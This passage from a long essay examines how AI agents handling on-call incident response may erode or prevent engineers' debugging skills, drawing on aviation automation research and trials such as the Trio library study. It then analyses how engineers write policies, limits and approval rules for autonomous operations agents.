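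The experimenters also secretly switched off the warnings for failed instruments and introduced three faults. They gave the pilot a wrong compass heading and then a wrong altitude, while duplicate instruments elsewhere in the cockpit stayed correct. For the third fault, they blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so all the airspeed readings in the cockpit agreed but were wrong. Casner and colleagues report that pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with navigating and recognising failures than with controlling the aircraft.

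About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. In the manual-control tests, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was on and 6.9% of the time when they flew from basic instruments. Their performance on the cognitive tasks was associated with how often their minds wandered while automation was flying. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they stay actively engaged in supervising.

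The study was small and tested each pilot only once. It had no scores from before the automation, so nobody can say how much skill any pilot had lost. Eleven of the 16 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, while none practised beacon navigation, so lack of practice could explain part of the apparent difference between kinds of skill. It can't easily explain all of it, because only two pilots ever practised without the flight director as well, and the group still flew well that way. Mind-wandering may wear skills down, or pilots whose skills are already weaker may find it harder to stay involved.

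### What incident response has in common with flying

Incident response resembles the cognitive half of the experiment. The physical part of an engineer's job is typing, which she does all day. In an incident, she has to keep track of what the system is doing, what has changed and what she has already tried, and notice when a measurement doesn't make sense. Casner described the pilot's version of this to Inside Science: "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it." The blocked airspeed sensors also resemble Palcuie's cache failure, where the graphs pointed to the wrong cause.

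If engineers are like pilots, they will keep the skill that matters least. They may also start with less skill. Few engineers can have anywhere near 17,844 hours of experience with incidents, and reviewers before Arthur and colleagues regarded overlearning, or practising beyond proficiency, as the most important protection against decay. Arthur and colleagues found that overlearning had only a weak effect, but just 30 of their results included any information about it, and those covered a narrow range.

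The comparison is also unfair to engineers because the pilots had stopped practising the method of navigation they did badly at. An engineer whose agents handle her incidents probably still reads logs and changes code in her other work, which uses some of the knowledge she needs for incidents. How much this protects her skills depends on whether agents take over that work too.

### What engineers say about their own skills

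Direct evidence on software engineers is weaker because much of it is self-reported. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and 55% used it daily for debugging. The survey wasn't specifically about on-call work, but debugging is a large part of both on-call work and the respondents' jobs.

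Several interviewees worried that their skills were fading. One said that engineers who debug a hard problem by hand read a lot of irrelevant code and documentation, but in doing so are "building a model of how the system works". Claude goes straight to the problem, so they build less of that model. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall the details in conversation, but now has to ask Claude.

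Others were less concerned. One said, "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer", but thought the skills could come back if needed. Research on relearning gives this some support, as long as the skills aren't needed during an outage. Another engineer rejected the idea of getting rusty because it assumes that coding will one day return to how it was before these tools. That is reasonable for someone who writes new software, but less convincing for on-call work, where an agent can hand an incident back to a person at any time.

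Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that may fade through using it. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". A security engineer described Claude proposing a clever but dangerous solution, the kind a talented junior might propose, that only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. The paradox is Bainbridge's argument applied to code, and it explains why fading skills would matter, but it isn't evidence that they have faded.

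Anthropic also analysed 200,000 internal transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent, which provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1 per transcript, so engineers were taking a smaller part in each task. Still, more than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work, which suggests that they were checking most of it. They were using Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which are now old models, and may well check less today.

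### How far to trust these accounts

Anthropic is open about the survey's weaknesses. It got 68 responses from posts on internal chat channels and 64 from people it contacted directly, and it interviewed the first 53 to respond, so people with strong feelings about Claude may be overrepresented. The responses also weren't anonymous, since the first item on Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is the respondent's name. Employees of a company that sells Claude had some reason to be positive about it, which makes their complaints about lost skill more believable, though they could be sincere and still mistaken.

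Developers can misjudge how fast they are working. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) describes a randomised trial by the research organisation METR in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they had AI tools. They had predicted that the tools would make them 24% faster, and they still reported feeling faster despite the slowdown. Judging one's unaided skill is probably harder than judging one's speed, since an engineer who always has Claude available rarely finds out what she can do without it.

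Larger surveys of productivity don't show whether someone could do the same work without AI. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much more value they created with AI. That question measures output better than one about speed, because estimates of speed can mislead when AI changes which tasks people take on.

Joyner and colleagues, whom Farrag also cites, warn that AI assistants may weaken cognitive skills in ways that users can't detect in themselves. The warning is plausible, but it builds on aviation research, including the study by Casner and colleagues, so it shouldn't count as a second, independent finding about software engineers.

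A change in habits can also look like a loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers who supervised coding agents took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would follow its plan or that code was correct because it passed its tests. These developers may have been able to check more carefully but decided that it wasn't worth the time. If so, a stricter review process might solve the problem. If they could no longer find the errors, they would need practice instead. The only way to find out which is true is to see what they can do without the agent.

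*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and academic staff at a German institute over about six months, with between 21 and 36 people each time. Daily use of AI rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. Participants also attempted four mathematical problems. The proportion of correct answers was 95.2% on the easiest and 47.8% on the hardest, where participants' confidence in their answers exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points, a warning about overconfidence on hard problems. The gap in accuracy is between easy and hard problems, so it isn't evidence that anyone's skill declined over the six months. Participants could also use ChatGPT, some of them changed from one round to the next, and there was no comparison group without AI.

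None of these studies measured how well on-call engineers debug without help both before and after agents took over their incidents. The closest available estimates are therefore the rates at which other skills decay, which may not apply to debugging. A company could get a better estimate by giving its engineers unfamiliar faults to diagnose without an agent, repeating the exercise every few months with new faults of similar difficulty, and comparing engineers whose agents handle most incidents with those who still handle their own. It would have to start while enough engineers still do the work by hand, because otherwise it would have no baseline.

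## Whether newcomers form the skills at all

In one respect, never-skilling is easier to test than skill loss, because researchers don't have to wait for a skill to fade. They can give people something new to learn, let half of them use AI, and test everyone without it an hour later.

### A trial with an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran this kind of trial with 52 developers who had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for the programming language Python. Trio handles asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a database. Engineers often learn this kind of programming on the job.

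Participants did a short warm-up without AI and then had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other was to write a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had written instructions and web search. A random half also had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which could see their code and would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and Trio's concepts. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says participants knew a quiz would follow but were told to work quickly.

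The group with the assistant averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the group without it about 67%. The standardised difference (*d*) was 0.738, which means that, if scores were normally distributed, the average person with the assistant did about as well as someone at the 23rd percentile of the other group. A gap at least this large would occur in about one in a hundred trials if the assistant made no difference (*p* = 0.010). The averages are slightly uncertain because the gap of 4.15 points out of 27 is 15 percentage points, but Shen and Tamkin give it as 17.

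Participants with the assistant scored lower and were not clearly faster. They finished in roughly 23 minutes and the others in 25, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.391). Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But the trial's design probably hid some of the time that AI can save. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the assistant made participants faster, and those without it often got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main trial. Even with these hints, 4 of the 26 people without the assistant did not finish the second task, while everyone with it did. Those four had less practice with the material in the quiz, but their group still scored higher.

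Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more and only 4 for three years or less. They were new to Trio but not to programming. People without the assistant scored higher on average at every level of experience, though four people are too few to show much about beginners.

### What people learn from errors

The two groups' scores differed most on the debugging questions and least on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant encountered more bugs. The group without it met a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the group that had it. Of the 12 participants who finished both tasks without an error, 10 had the assistant.

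Many errors were mistyped names, which don't teach much. Others came from misunderstanding how asynchronous code works. In Python, calling an asynchronous function only prepares the work, and the programmer has to add the word "await" to run it. If she forgets, Python displays a warning that the function was never awaited, and she has to work out what that means. The quiz covered the same concept, and people with the assistant met far fewer of these errors.

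*Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026) summarises two older theories of learning that predict this result. Manu Kapur's theory of productive failure holds that people understand a method better if they try the problem and fail before someone teaches them the method, because they learn from their failed attempts which features of the problem matter. Robert Bjork's idea of desirable difficulties is that some conditions that slow people down in practice help them later remember and apply what they learned. Both theories imply that easy success early on is a poor sign of learning.

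In the slow payment incident, the engineer who wrongly suspects a recent release has to ask what else could have been getting worse for two days. The next time she sees a gradual slowdown, she may not start with releases. If an agent tells her straight away that the connection pool is misconfigured, she never makes the wrong prediction and so can't learn from it.

The trial supports this explanation only indirectly. Shen and Tamkin randomised who got the assistant, not who ran into errors, and the groups differed in other ways too. People without the assistant spent more time actively coding and may have read more carefully. One participant who had the assistant admitted to getting lazy and reading the introduction to Trio less closely than usual. Shen and Tamkin also didn't preregister the breakdown by question type, so another trial is needed to confirm the debugging gap. And productive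 failure includes teaching afterwards, so an engineer who struggles through an outage may learn very little if nobody later explains it to her.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Not everyone with the assistant did badly. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and grouped 24 of the 26 participants who had the assistant by how they used it.

| What participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
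|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the assistant fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

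The last group is the most worrying for engineers who supervise agents. These people had the assistant solve the problems they ran into, and they had the lowest scores and took the longest. Those who asked only about concepts also met many errors but resolved them on their own. Seeing an error may teach little unless the person has to find the cause. But the two highest scorers let the assistant write their code and then questioned it until they understood, so struggling with errors may not be the only way to learn, though two people are very little evidence for that.

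Nobody assigned participants to these groups, so the table can't show that the way people worked caused their scores. Someone may paste in an error message and ask for a fix because they don't understand asynchronous programming well enough to ask a good question about it. Poor understanding could therefore lead to the habit as well as result from it. Anthropic also says the analysis doesn't establish cause.

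The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. This could mean that thoughtful users lose nothing. But these 12 may simply have been the stronger half of their group, in which case they should be compared with the stronger half of the group without AI. The size of the effect implies that scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. If scores were also normally distributed, the stronger half of the group without AI averaged a little over 80%, and even the thoughtful users lost something. The true loss could be anywhere between zero and that gap, and only a trial in which researchers tell people how to use the assistant could settle the question.

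Screen recordings are also an imperfect guide to effort. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of ten developers using a coding agent, notes that they capture interaction but not thinking, since people can read closely without touching anything. Shen and Tamkin found that people who retyped the assistant's code scored no better than those who pasted it, which suggests that the effort of typing isn't enough for learning.

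### How far the trial applies to on-call work

The trial lasted about an hour and the quiz came straight afterwards, while engineers form their skills over months or years. The gap could close as people kept using Trio and met the errors they had missed. But if difficulty mainly helps people remember, as Bjork's theory implies, a test a month later might show a bigger gap than one on the same day. Participants' jobs also didn't depend on knowing Trio, so they had less reason to learn it properly than an engineer who will be on call next week.

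The assistant in the trial only answered questions, so participants still had to decide what to ask. Shen and Tamkin think an agent, which needs less from its user, would harm learning more. This is plausible, but their trial didn't test it. The trial also didn't involve incidents. Its quiz covered concepts from one library that participants had used a few minutes earlier, whereas an engineer on call has to reason about a large system built mostly by other people.

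### A trial with a coding agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web-based variant of noughts and crosses with 25 squares. One group used an agent that edited their files directly and showed them each change to accept or reject. The other used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write the program themselves.

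The trial by Balepur and colleagues compares two kinds of AI and has no group without it, partly because people who agree to work without AI often use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, about a third and then a quarter of the people in the groups without AI used it despite the rule.

Students with the agent finished sooner than the chatbot users, and their games met more of the requirements. They then scored much lower on 12 questions about their own code (*d* above 0.80). They had seen the agent's changes and summaries, but they learned less from reading these than the chatbot users learned from writing the code. Even the best-scoring agent users, who accepted its changes one file at a time, scored below the chatbot group's average. An engineer who approves repairs at Google's L2 learns about her system in much the same way, by reviewing work she didn't do.

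Some of this gap is unsurprising, because half the questions tested whether students recognised parts of their own program, and people tend to remember what they wrote. The rest tested whether students knew what a piece of code was for or could predict how the website would behave after a change. Agent users did worse on every type of question except prediction. This exception matters because predicting the effect of a change is the skill an engineer most needs before she approves a repair. However, each student answered at most three prediction questions.

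Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features using only the chatbot for help. The two groups did about equally well. Students who had used the agent started from better code but understood it less, and Balepur and colleagues think these effects roughly cancelled out. When they adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent users did worse. This adjusted result is weaker evidence than the rest of the trial, because the agent had changed the quality of the first version.

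The students also took a web programming test before they started. Chatbot users who scored higher built better games. Agent users built about equally good games whatever their scores, but those who scored lower understood less of what they had made. A manager who saw only the agent users' finished games couldn't have told the stronger students from the weaker ones. This is the best evidence so far for the suspicion that never-skilling is hard to notice.

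The results agree with Shen and Tamkin's but don't replicate them. Balepur and colleagues tested whether students understood a program they had just made, and a student can fail that test without having learned less about programming in general. The study also used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that newer agents have overtaken. A better agent needs fewer corrections, so its user has even less reason to look at the code.

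### Juniors with a fault to find

*From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026) came closer to a real incident than the two trials, neither of which asked anyone to work out why a system had stopped working. In the summer of 2025, Feng and colleagues asked five senior engineers to break familiar jobs into steps and say which steps took judgement, a method known as applied cognitive task analysis. The engineers then rated the resulting problems by how well they showed the difference experience makes. They favoured a web application that hangs in production with no error message, which one of them had encountered in real life. The researchers built a version with three bugs. One sent certain page requests to the wrong place, another made a page redraw itself endlessly, and the third made loading pages appear twice.

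Ten other engineers, with at most a year's experience, had 30 minutes to repair it using the coding agent Cursor. Five fixed all three bugs, in between 13 and 26 minutes, even though senior engineers had picked the problem because it demands experience. Three fixed two bugs, one fixed one, and one fixed none.

The juniors could do so without understanding much. When Feng and colleagues asked them to rate their understanding of the code from 1 to 5, half chose 2 and nobody chose 5, though half an hour is a short time to learn an unfamiliar application. Their average confidence that they could code without AI fell from 3.9 to 3.3 out of 5 over the session, with 6 of the 10 rating themselves lower.

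The junior who fixed nothing had hesitated to let the agent make changes and asked it conceptual questions instead. This approach was associated with good quiz scores in the Trio trial, but here it left the application broken when time ran out. Another junior used the agent to fix all three bugs, then asked it how the fixes worked and took notes. That junior took 26 minutes, twice as long as the fastest. These are only two people, but they illustrate how the approach that teaches an engineer most may be the wrong one during an outage, when customers are waiting. The second junior avoided having to choose between learning and a quick repair by learning afterwards, and an engineer on call could do the same if her team gave her the time.

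Five more seniors then reviewed the juniors' code, postmortems and prompts without knowing whose they were. They wanted juniors to understand the problem before changing anything and to make small, testable changes. Three wanted them to use ordinary tools such as logs and debuggers as well as AI. One described a "prompting spiral", in which a junior kept asking for another fix without reading the previous one. The seniors' criticism seems fair, but Feng and colleagues had shown them the three bugs beforehand, so the right approach may have looked more obvious to them than it was.

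The seniors disagreed about how AI affects juniors in general. One complained that junior engineers often tell him something is broken without offering a guess as to why. Another thought AI could help them "create messes faster" and learn from the results. On this view, the argument about errors favours AI. If an agent lets a junior try five ideas in the time one used to take, she could learn from more failures, as long as she notices them and finds out why they happened.

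All ten juniors used AI, so the study can't show whether AI helped or harmed their skills. Without it, they might have understood the application just as poorly and fixed fewer bugs.

### Interviews in Seoul

Yu and Moon of Seoul National University interviewed eight students or recent graduates and six senior engineers in March 2026. The younger group had started university before tools like ChatGPT became common and finished their courses using them, so they could compare studying with and without the tools.

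Both groups said that newcomers lack knowledge of what bad work looks like. One student reported having seen only good examples and not knowing what bad ones looked like. A senior said that people earn the senior title by knowing how work should not be done, and that juniors can't learn this now. Palcuie's distrust of a sudden rise in requests is the same kind of knowledge. Someone who has seen only the correct diagnosis may not know there was a wrong one to avoid.

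Another student got the same grade in two courses but felt he had learned much more in the one where he relied less on ChatGPT. The courses were different and the only measure of learning was his own impression, so this is further from a controlled comparison than Yu and Moon suggest. Still, it shows how a grade could stay the same while learning falls, as the finished games stayed the same in Balepur and colleagues' trial.

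The interviews are more useful for judging whether people can choose to use AI in the ways that seem to preserve learning, which short trials can't address. This student did his assignments himself at first. The course graded students against one another, so he gave up when classmates who used ChatGPT were getting nearly perfect marks. Another student kept trying to avoid shortcuts but took them when he ran out of time. A company that tells its juniors to investigate incidents thoughtfully but judges them on how quickly they close each one would probably see the same behaviour.

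Seniors said that AI now lets them do the routine work they used to give to juniors. A start-up founder had let many of his juniors go and noticed no effect on output. He had learned his trade through this sort of work, debugging every day as a part-time developer. But a senior at a large company said that juniors there still did much the same work and learned the same things, while also using AI. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training at large companies may protect juniors, though six interviews are too few to test this. A third senior's team has newcomers take a trivial correction, such as adding a missing full stop, through the whole release process, and then gives them larger problems without explaining how to solve them.

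Yu and Moon recruited participants through personal and professional contacts, and say that 14 interviews can't show how common these experiences are. They didn't test anyone's skill. The students' belief that they learned more before AI may be accurate, but people also tend to remember hard work as more valuable once it is over.

### When AI help might teach

Evidence also suggests that AI helps inexperienced workers most. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which customer-support workers resolved 15% more issues on average with an AI assistant. Less experienced and less skilled workers tended to gain the most, and studies of consulting, legal questions and writing found the same.

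When novices catch up with experts by using an AI assistant, they may have learned from it, or it may be supplying skills they still lack. Finding out which requires measuring their performance without the assistant. Shen and Tamkin mention two studies that did this in other kinds of work. Wu and colleagues found that AI improved people's writing, but the improvement did not carry over to later tasks they did alone. Wiles and colleagues found that consultants without technical backgrounds could do data science tasks with AI, but lost the ability when it was taken away. They compared the AI to an exoskeleton, a powered frame that makes the wearer stronger only while it is on.

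AI designed to teach may build skills better than AI designed to finish the job. *Prompt Coach* (2026) evaluates a tutor that uses questions to help developers write better instructions for code-generating AI. It reports a large effect after a single 60-minute session with 15 developers at one organisation. The study didn't compare the tutor with other ways of teaching, so an hour with a good manual might have worked as well, and writing instructions for AI isn't the skill that engineers are in danger of missing. But the result is consistent with the high scores of participants who used the Trio assistant to ask for explanations.

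The findings may conflict less than they seem to, partly because the tasks differed. Much of customer support involves applying familiar knowledge to another case, while the Trio participants had to learn something new. Anthropic suggests that AI may speed up work people already know how to do and slow the learning of new skills. If so, an operations agent could help a veteran engineer get more done while making it harder for a junior on the same team to learn.

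Feedback could matter too. A support worker often finds out fairly soon whether her answer solved the customer's problem, and can use that with the next customer. Many repetitions might teach her something even if the assistant does part of the thinking each time. The Trio participants had only two tasks before the quiz. An on-call engineer is somewhere between these cases, because she can quickly see whether a repair worked but may wait months for a similar fault.

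Shen and Tamkin favour effort as the explanation, and it fits most of the results. The people who tried to understand the code scored well with or without AI. So did the agent users in Balepur and colleagues' trial who checked each file, although they also started with more knowledge. When an assistant gives only hints, the user still has to do some of the work. When it gives finished answers, she needs her own reason to make the effort, and in the interviews even students who wanted to make it often didn't.

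Whether newcomers form skills may also depend on whether the assistant passes on how experts work or only what they would produce. A support worker who sees a suggested reply can learn how a good colleague would calm an angry customer and reuse the approach. Finished code shows much less of how its author worked. Google's AI Operator, an operations agent, follows examples of how human experts investigated past incidents, so a junior engineer who reads its work might pick up their methods. But she might also pick up an agent's bad habits, such as Claude's tendency to mistake a broken cache for a lack of capacity, without the experience to recognize them.

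All these explanations depend on the learner still taking part in the work. The support workers resolved issues with AI's help, and the Trio participants at least had to submit some code. When an agent resolves a minor incident by itself overnight, as Google allows at L3, the junior on call doesn't get even the weaker practice these studies measured.

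## What setting policy for an automated system requires

An engineer whose agents repair incidents overnight makes her most important decisions beforehand, when she writes the policy they follow. The narrator of AWS's story spends most of the week on this work, turning business goals into instructions agents can act on. Whether juniors can learn it without debugging outages depends on how much of it a person could do well using only records and careful reasoning.

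### Goals with gaps in them

The narrator's example of a clear-sounding instruction is "optimize for cost while maintaining p99 latency below 200ms." The latency condition means that 99% of requests must finish in under 200 milliseconds. As the narrator points out, the agent still has to handle conflicting signals, change its priorities between traffic spikes and quiet periods, and recognize when security or compliance rules override other goals. Where the policy has a gap, the agent makes its own choice. Unlike a coding mistake, which often produces an error message, a mistake in the policy can lead to a reasonable-looking but wrong decision at 3 a.m., which the engineer discovers from a report on the harm to customers.

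The narrator's list is incomplete. The instruction also leaves these questions open:

- Over what period should the agent calculate the percentile? A terrible minute disappears in a daily figure.
- Which requests count? If a small region gets 0.9% of the traffic, every request there could time out while the global p99 stays below 200 ms.
- Do failed requests count? A server that immediately returns an error is very fast.
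- How slow can the slowest 1% be? If a web page makes 100 independent requests, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is in that 1%.
- How may the agent save money? It could move the service to spot instances, which are cheap servers that the cloud provider can take back at short notice.
- How much spare capacity should it keep?

Leaving out spare capacity could be the most dangerous of these gaps, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a service gets 307 requests a second, shared equally between identical servers that can each process 100 a second on average. In the simplest standard model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and take a random time to process, the 99th percentile of latency in seconds is

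p99 = ln(100) ÷ (100 − *r*)

where *r* is the number of requests reaching each server per second. With six servers, p99 is about 94 ms. An agent told to cut costs can remove two of them, because with four servers p99 is 198 ms and still meets the target. But if one of the four then fails, the other three get 102 requests a second each, which is more than they can process, and the queues grow until requests time out. With five servers, the service could have lost one and stayed within the target.

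An engineer who has seen a service collapse like this would probably ask for the fifth server. Someone who has studied queueing theory but never been on call might ask for it too. A junior engineer can learn some of the knowledge needed for good policy from textbooks.

### Conflicts and limits

Goals that are sensible separately can conflict. In the AWS story, one agent shuts down servers to save money and another starts them again to protect performance. They repeat this for several minutes, though neither breaks its own policy. This could happen if the cost agent may remove servers whenever latency is below 200 ms and the performance agent adds them whenever it is above 150 ms, so that both would act at 170 ms.

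The engineer can solve this by setting a latency limit and letting the cost agent save money only within it, with a gap between the threshold for removing servers and the threshold for restoring them. Other conflicts are harder to settle in advance. The narrator describes a security agent that can block a release because it depends on unpatched software. If the blocked release also contains the repair for an outage, somebody has to compare the two risks rather than automatically put security first.

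Because no one can foresee every conflict, engineers also limit how much damage a single action can do. In the story, no agent can shut down more than a fixed percentage of capacity in one action, move traffic between regions without confirmation, or approve its own request for more authority. These limits apply however good the agent's record is. But limiting each action isn't enough, because an agent that is allowed to remove 10% of the remaining servers at a time can remove more than half of them in seven actions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe limits on how often Google's agents can act and automatic cut-outs that stop runaway loops. They also want the underlying tools to be incapable of taking down the whole service, whoever is using them.

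Engineers need to know the odd details of a system to write such limits well. *The Evolution of Automation at Google*, a chapter from an older book on SRE, describes a large database cluster whose machines had 12 disks each. Engineers had left the first disk unused for speed. A year later, an automated process treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine held no data and was safe to wipe. It immediately wiped all the data in the cluster, though Google had live copies elsewhere. Anyone who had worked on that cluster might have known why the first disk was empty. A general course on writing policy could teach engineers to distrust indirect signs of safety, but not which signs would mislead them in their own systems.

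### When an agent has earned more freedom

The agents in the AWS story start with few permissions and gain more as their trust scores rise. Google tests agents against expert-verified incidents for the same purpose. An agent that proposes undoing a release gets credit only if it names the exact program and version.

The engineer has to decide how far an agent's success in ordinary conditions predicts its success in unusual ones. If an agent handles 59 incidents without a mistake, the team can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 5%, provided the incidents are independent and similar to the ones it will handle next. A team can collect 59 routine incidents fairly quickly, but it might need years to collect 59 during regional traffic peaks, when a mistake does more harm.

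She also has to decide what the agent should do in the meantime. A simple rule compares the cost of waiting for a person with the harm that person would prevent. Let *q* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, *h* the share of wrong actions a human reviewer catches, *C* the cost of a wrong action and *D* the cost of waiting for approval. If the agent acts alone, mistakes cost *qC* on average. If it asks, the company pays *D* every time, plus *q*(1 − *h*)*C* for the mistakes that the reviewer misses. Acting alone is cheaper when

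*qC* < *D* + *q*(1 − *h*)*C*

which simplifies to *D* > *q* × *h* × *C*.

Google's example of an action whose risk varies is draining, which means sending traffic away from a group of servers. This is usually low-risk but can be high-risk during a regional peak, when other servers have less spare capacity. The table uses invented numbers, with *D* = 15 and *q* = 0.05 throughout.

| Situation | *C* | *h* | *q* × *h* × *C* | Expected cost if the agent asks | Expected cost if it acts alone | Cheaper choice |
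|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 200 | 0.6 | 6 | 19 | 10 | Act alone |
| Regional peak | 1,000 | 0.6 | 30 | 35 | 50 | Ask |
| Regional peak, less skilled reviewers | 1,000 | 0.2 | 10 | 55 | 50 | Act alone |

In the last row, the rule favours autonomy because the reviewers have become worse, although the agent is no better than before. The choice is still right on these numbers, since reviewers who catch only one mistake in five aren't worth waiting for. But the cheapest option now costs 50 per action, up from 35. If the agent had improved enough to bring *q* down to 0.02, the rule would also have favoured autonomy, but the cost would have fallen to 20. A manager who sees only that the agent now acts alone at peak times can't tell whether the agent has improved or the reviewers have become worse.

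The change may also be hard to reverse. Once the agent acts alone at peak times, engineers stop reviewing its actions at those times and probably get worse at it. Under the rule, asking them again will be worthwhile only if they catch more than 30% of mistakes.

The rule does not account for reviewers rejecting correct repairs, which prolongs incidents. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a fuller criterion for choosing between a person and a machine to detect failures. It includes misses and false alarms by both, the costs of wrong decisions, the benefits of right ones, and how often failures occur. Suppose reviewers reject 10% of correct repairs and each rejection costs 100. This adds an average of 9.5 to the cost of asking at peak times, so asking is worthwhile only if reviewers catch more than 49% of mistakes. The cost of waiting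 may also rise at a peak, because each minute of an outage affects more customers. If *D* rose above 30, the agent should act alone even with the better reviewers.

### Which numbers come from records

A company can estimate *D* by timing approvals and calculating the cost of each minute of an incident. It can estimate *q* for routine incidents by checking an agent's proposals against the correct repairs. The reviewers' skill, *h*, is harder to estimate, because an approval looks the same whether the reviewer checked the action carefully or missed a mistake. A company could measure it by adding some deliberately wrong proposals to the queue, with safeguards to prevent anyone from carrying them out.

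Estimating *C*, the harm done by a wrong action, depends most on knowledge of past failures, because rare disasters can dominate the average. Marc Brooker, a senior AWS engineer, describes one kind of disaster in The Developing Dev's *AWS Distinguished Eng*, an interview from April 2026. A cache keeps copies of data so that fewer requests reach the database. If the cache empties, all the traffic goes to the database, which may become too overloaded to supply the data to refill the cache. The service then stays down even after the original fault is gone. Engineers call this a metastable failure. Brooker says that a team can go years without seeing one, but that such failures have probably contributed to most of the industry's biggest outages.

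Suppose that a wrong action normally costs 200, but one in 200 causes a metastable failure costing 100,000 (these numbers are also invented). The average cost is then about 700, and *q* × *h* × *C* rises from 6 to 21, so the agent should ask even in normal traffic. But a team that has recorded 50 wrong actions has a 78% chance of never having seen a metastable failure. If it hasn't, it would estimate the cost at 200 from its records and choose the wrong policy.

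Someone has to know that a serious failure is possible, though they need not have learned this by handling one. Brooker estimates that he has read between 3,000 and 4,000 postmortems, which cover far more incidents than anyone could handle personally. He says that most of his practical knowledge of large systems came from analysing postmortems and from being on call, which he did for about 15 years, so his career can't show whether reading alone would have been enough.

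Experience also helps an engineer divide situations into the right groups. An engineer who doesn't think to separate regional peaks from normal traffic would use a single average for *C*, and no later calculation would reveal the mistake.

### Overriding an agent

The rule covers classes of action, but an engineer watching an incident has to judge a single action. She may know that the agent is wrong 5% of the time without knowing whether it is wrong this time. The AWS narrator says that engineers who override an agent too often undermine its ability to learn, while those who override it too rarely let bad decisions cascade.

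Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that no one could write a complete formula for such decisions. Their examples are mostly military, but they apply the argument to other fields. On their account, a skilled person sees what matters in a situation, including things nobody told her to look for. She gets to know an AI system somewhat as a handler gets to know an animal, and learns the signs that it is near its limits.

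One of their arguments, that people would probably have built these abilities into the machines already if they could turn them into rules, is weak. Engineers keep turning old intuitions into software, as Somarouthu's team did with its 107 playbooks, so the lack of a rule today doesn't show that nobody can write one. Their practical advice is more convincing. Setting limits on a system requires some understanding of the mistakes it might make and how severe they could be. A person who lacks that understanding shouldn't deploy it, and one who lacks experience should wait until she has enough. But waiting doesn't give a junior engineer experience if the agents are already doing the work, which is the AWS narrator's worry.

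### The case for moving up

Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider it "counterproductive" to preserve such experience artificially, and their argument is stronger than someone worried about lost skills may think.

Part of the problem is the volume of code. If AI produces four to ten times as much, people can't review every line, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues think trying to do so leads to tired reviewers who approve everything. In the autonomy rule, *h* then falls because of the workload, however skilled the reviewers are. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want engineers to check designs, intentions and policies before AI writes the code, and to use separate agents for writing and testing it so that the same misunderstanding doesn't affect both.

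Another part is about speed. From 2005 to 2008, a team at Google looked after the databases behind its advertising products. When a main database went down, engineers took 30 to 90 minutes to switch to a replacement. The team wanted to move to a system that would restart databases once or twice a week, and it calculated that each switch would then have to cause less than 30 seconds of downtime. No procedure that relied on a person could be that fast. The team wrote software that switched databases within that limit 95% of the time, and its routine operational work on the databases fell by 95%. It used the time it saved to automate more work. Regular practice would have preserved the engineers' skill at switching databases by hand, but they would still have been too slow for the new system.

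Relying on intuition during an outage can also lead to mistakes. Google's *Being On-Call*, another chapter from the same book, warns that stress pushes people towards quick, habitual responses. An engineer who gets the same alert for the fourth time in a week, after three with the same outside cause, will be tempted to assume that cause again. Someone writing a policy between outages has time to look at the data, ask colleagues and test the policy, and may make better decisions than an experienced engineer who has just been woken by an alert.

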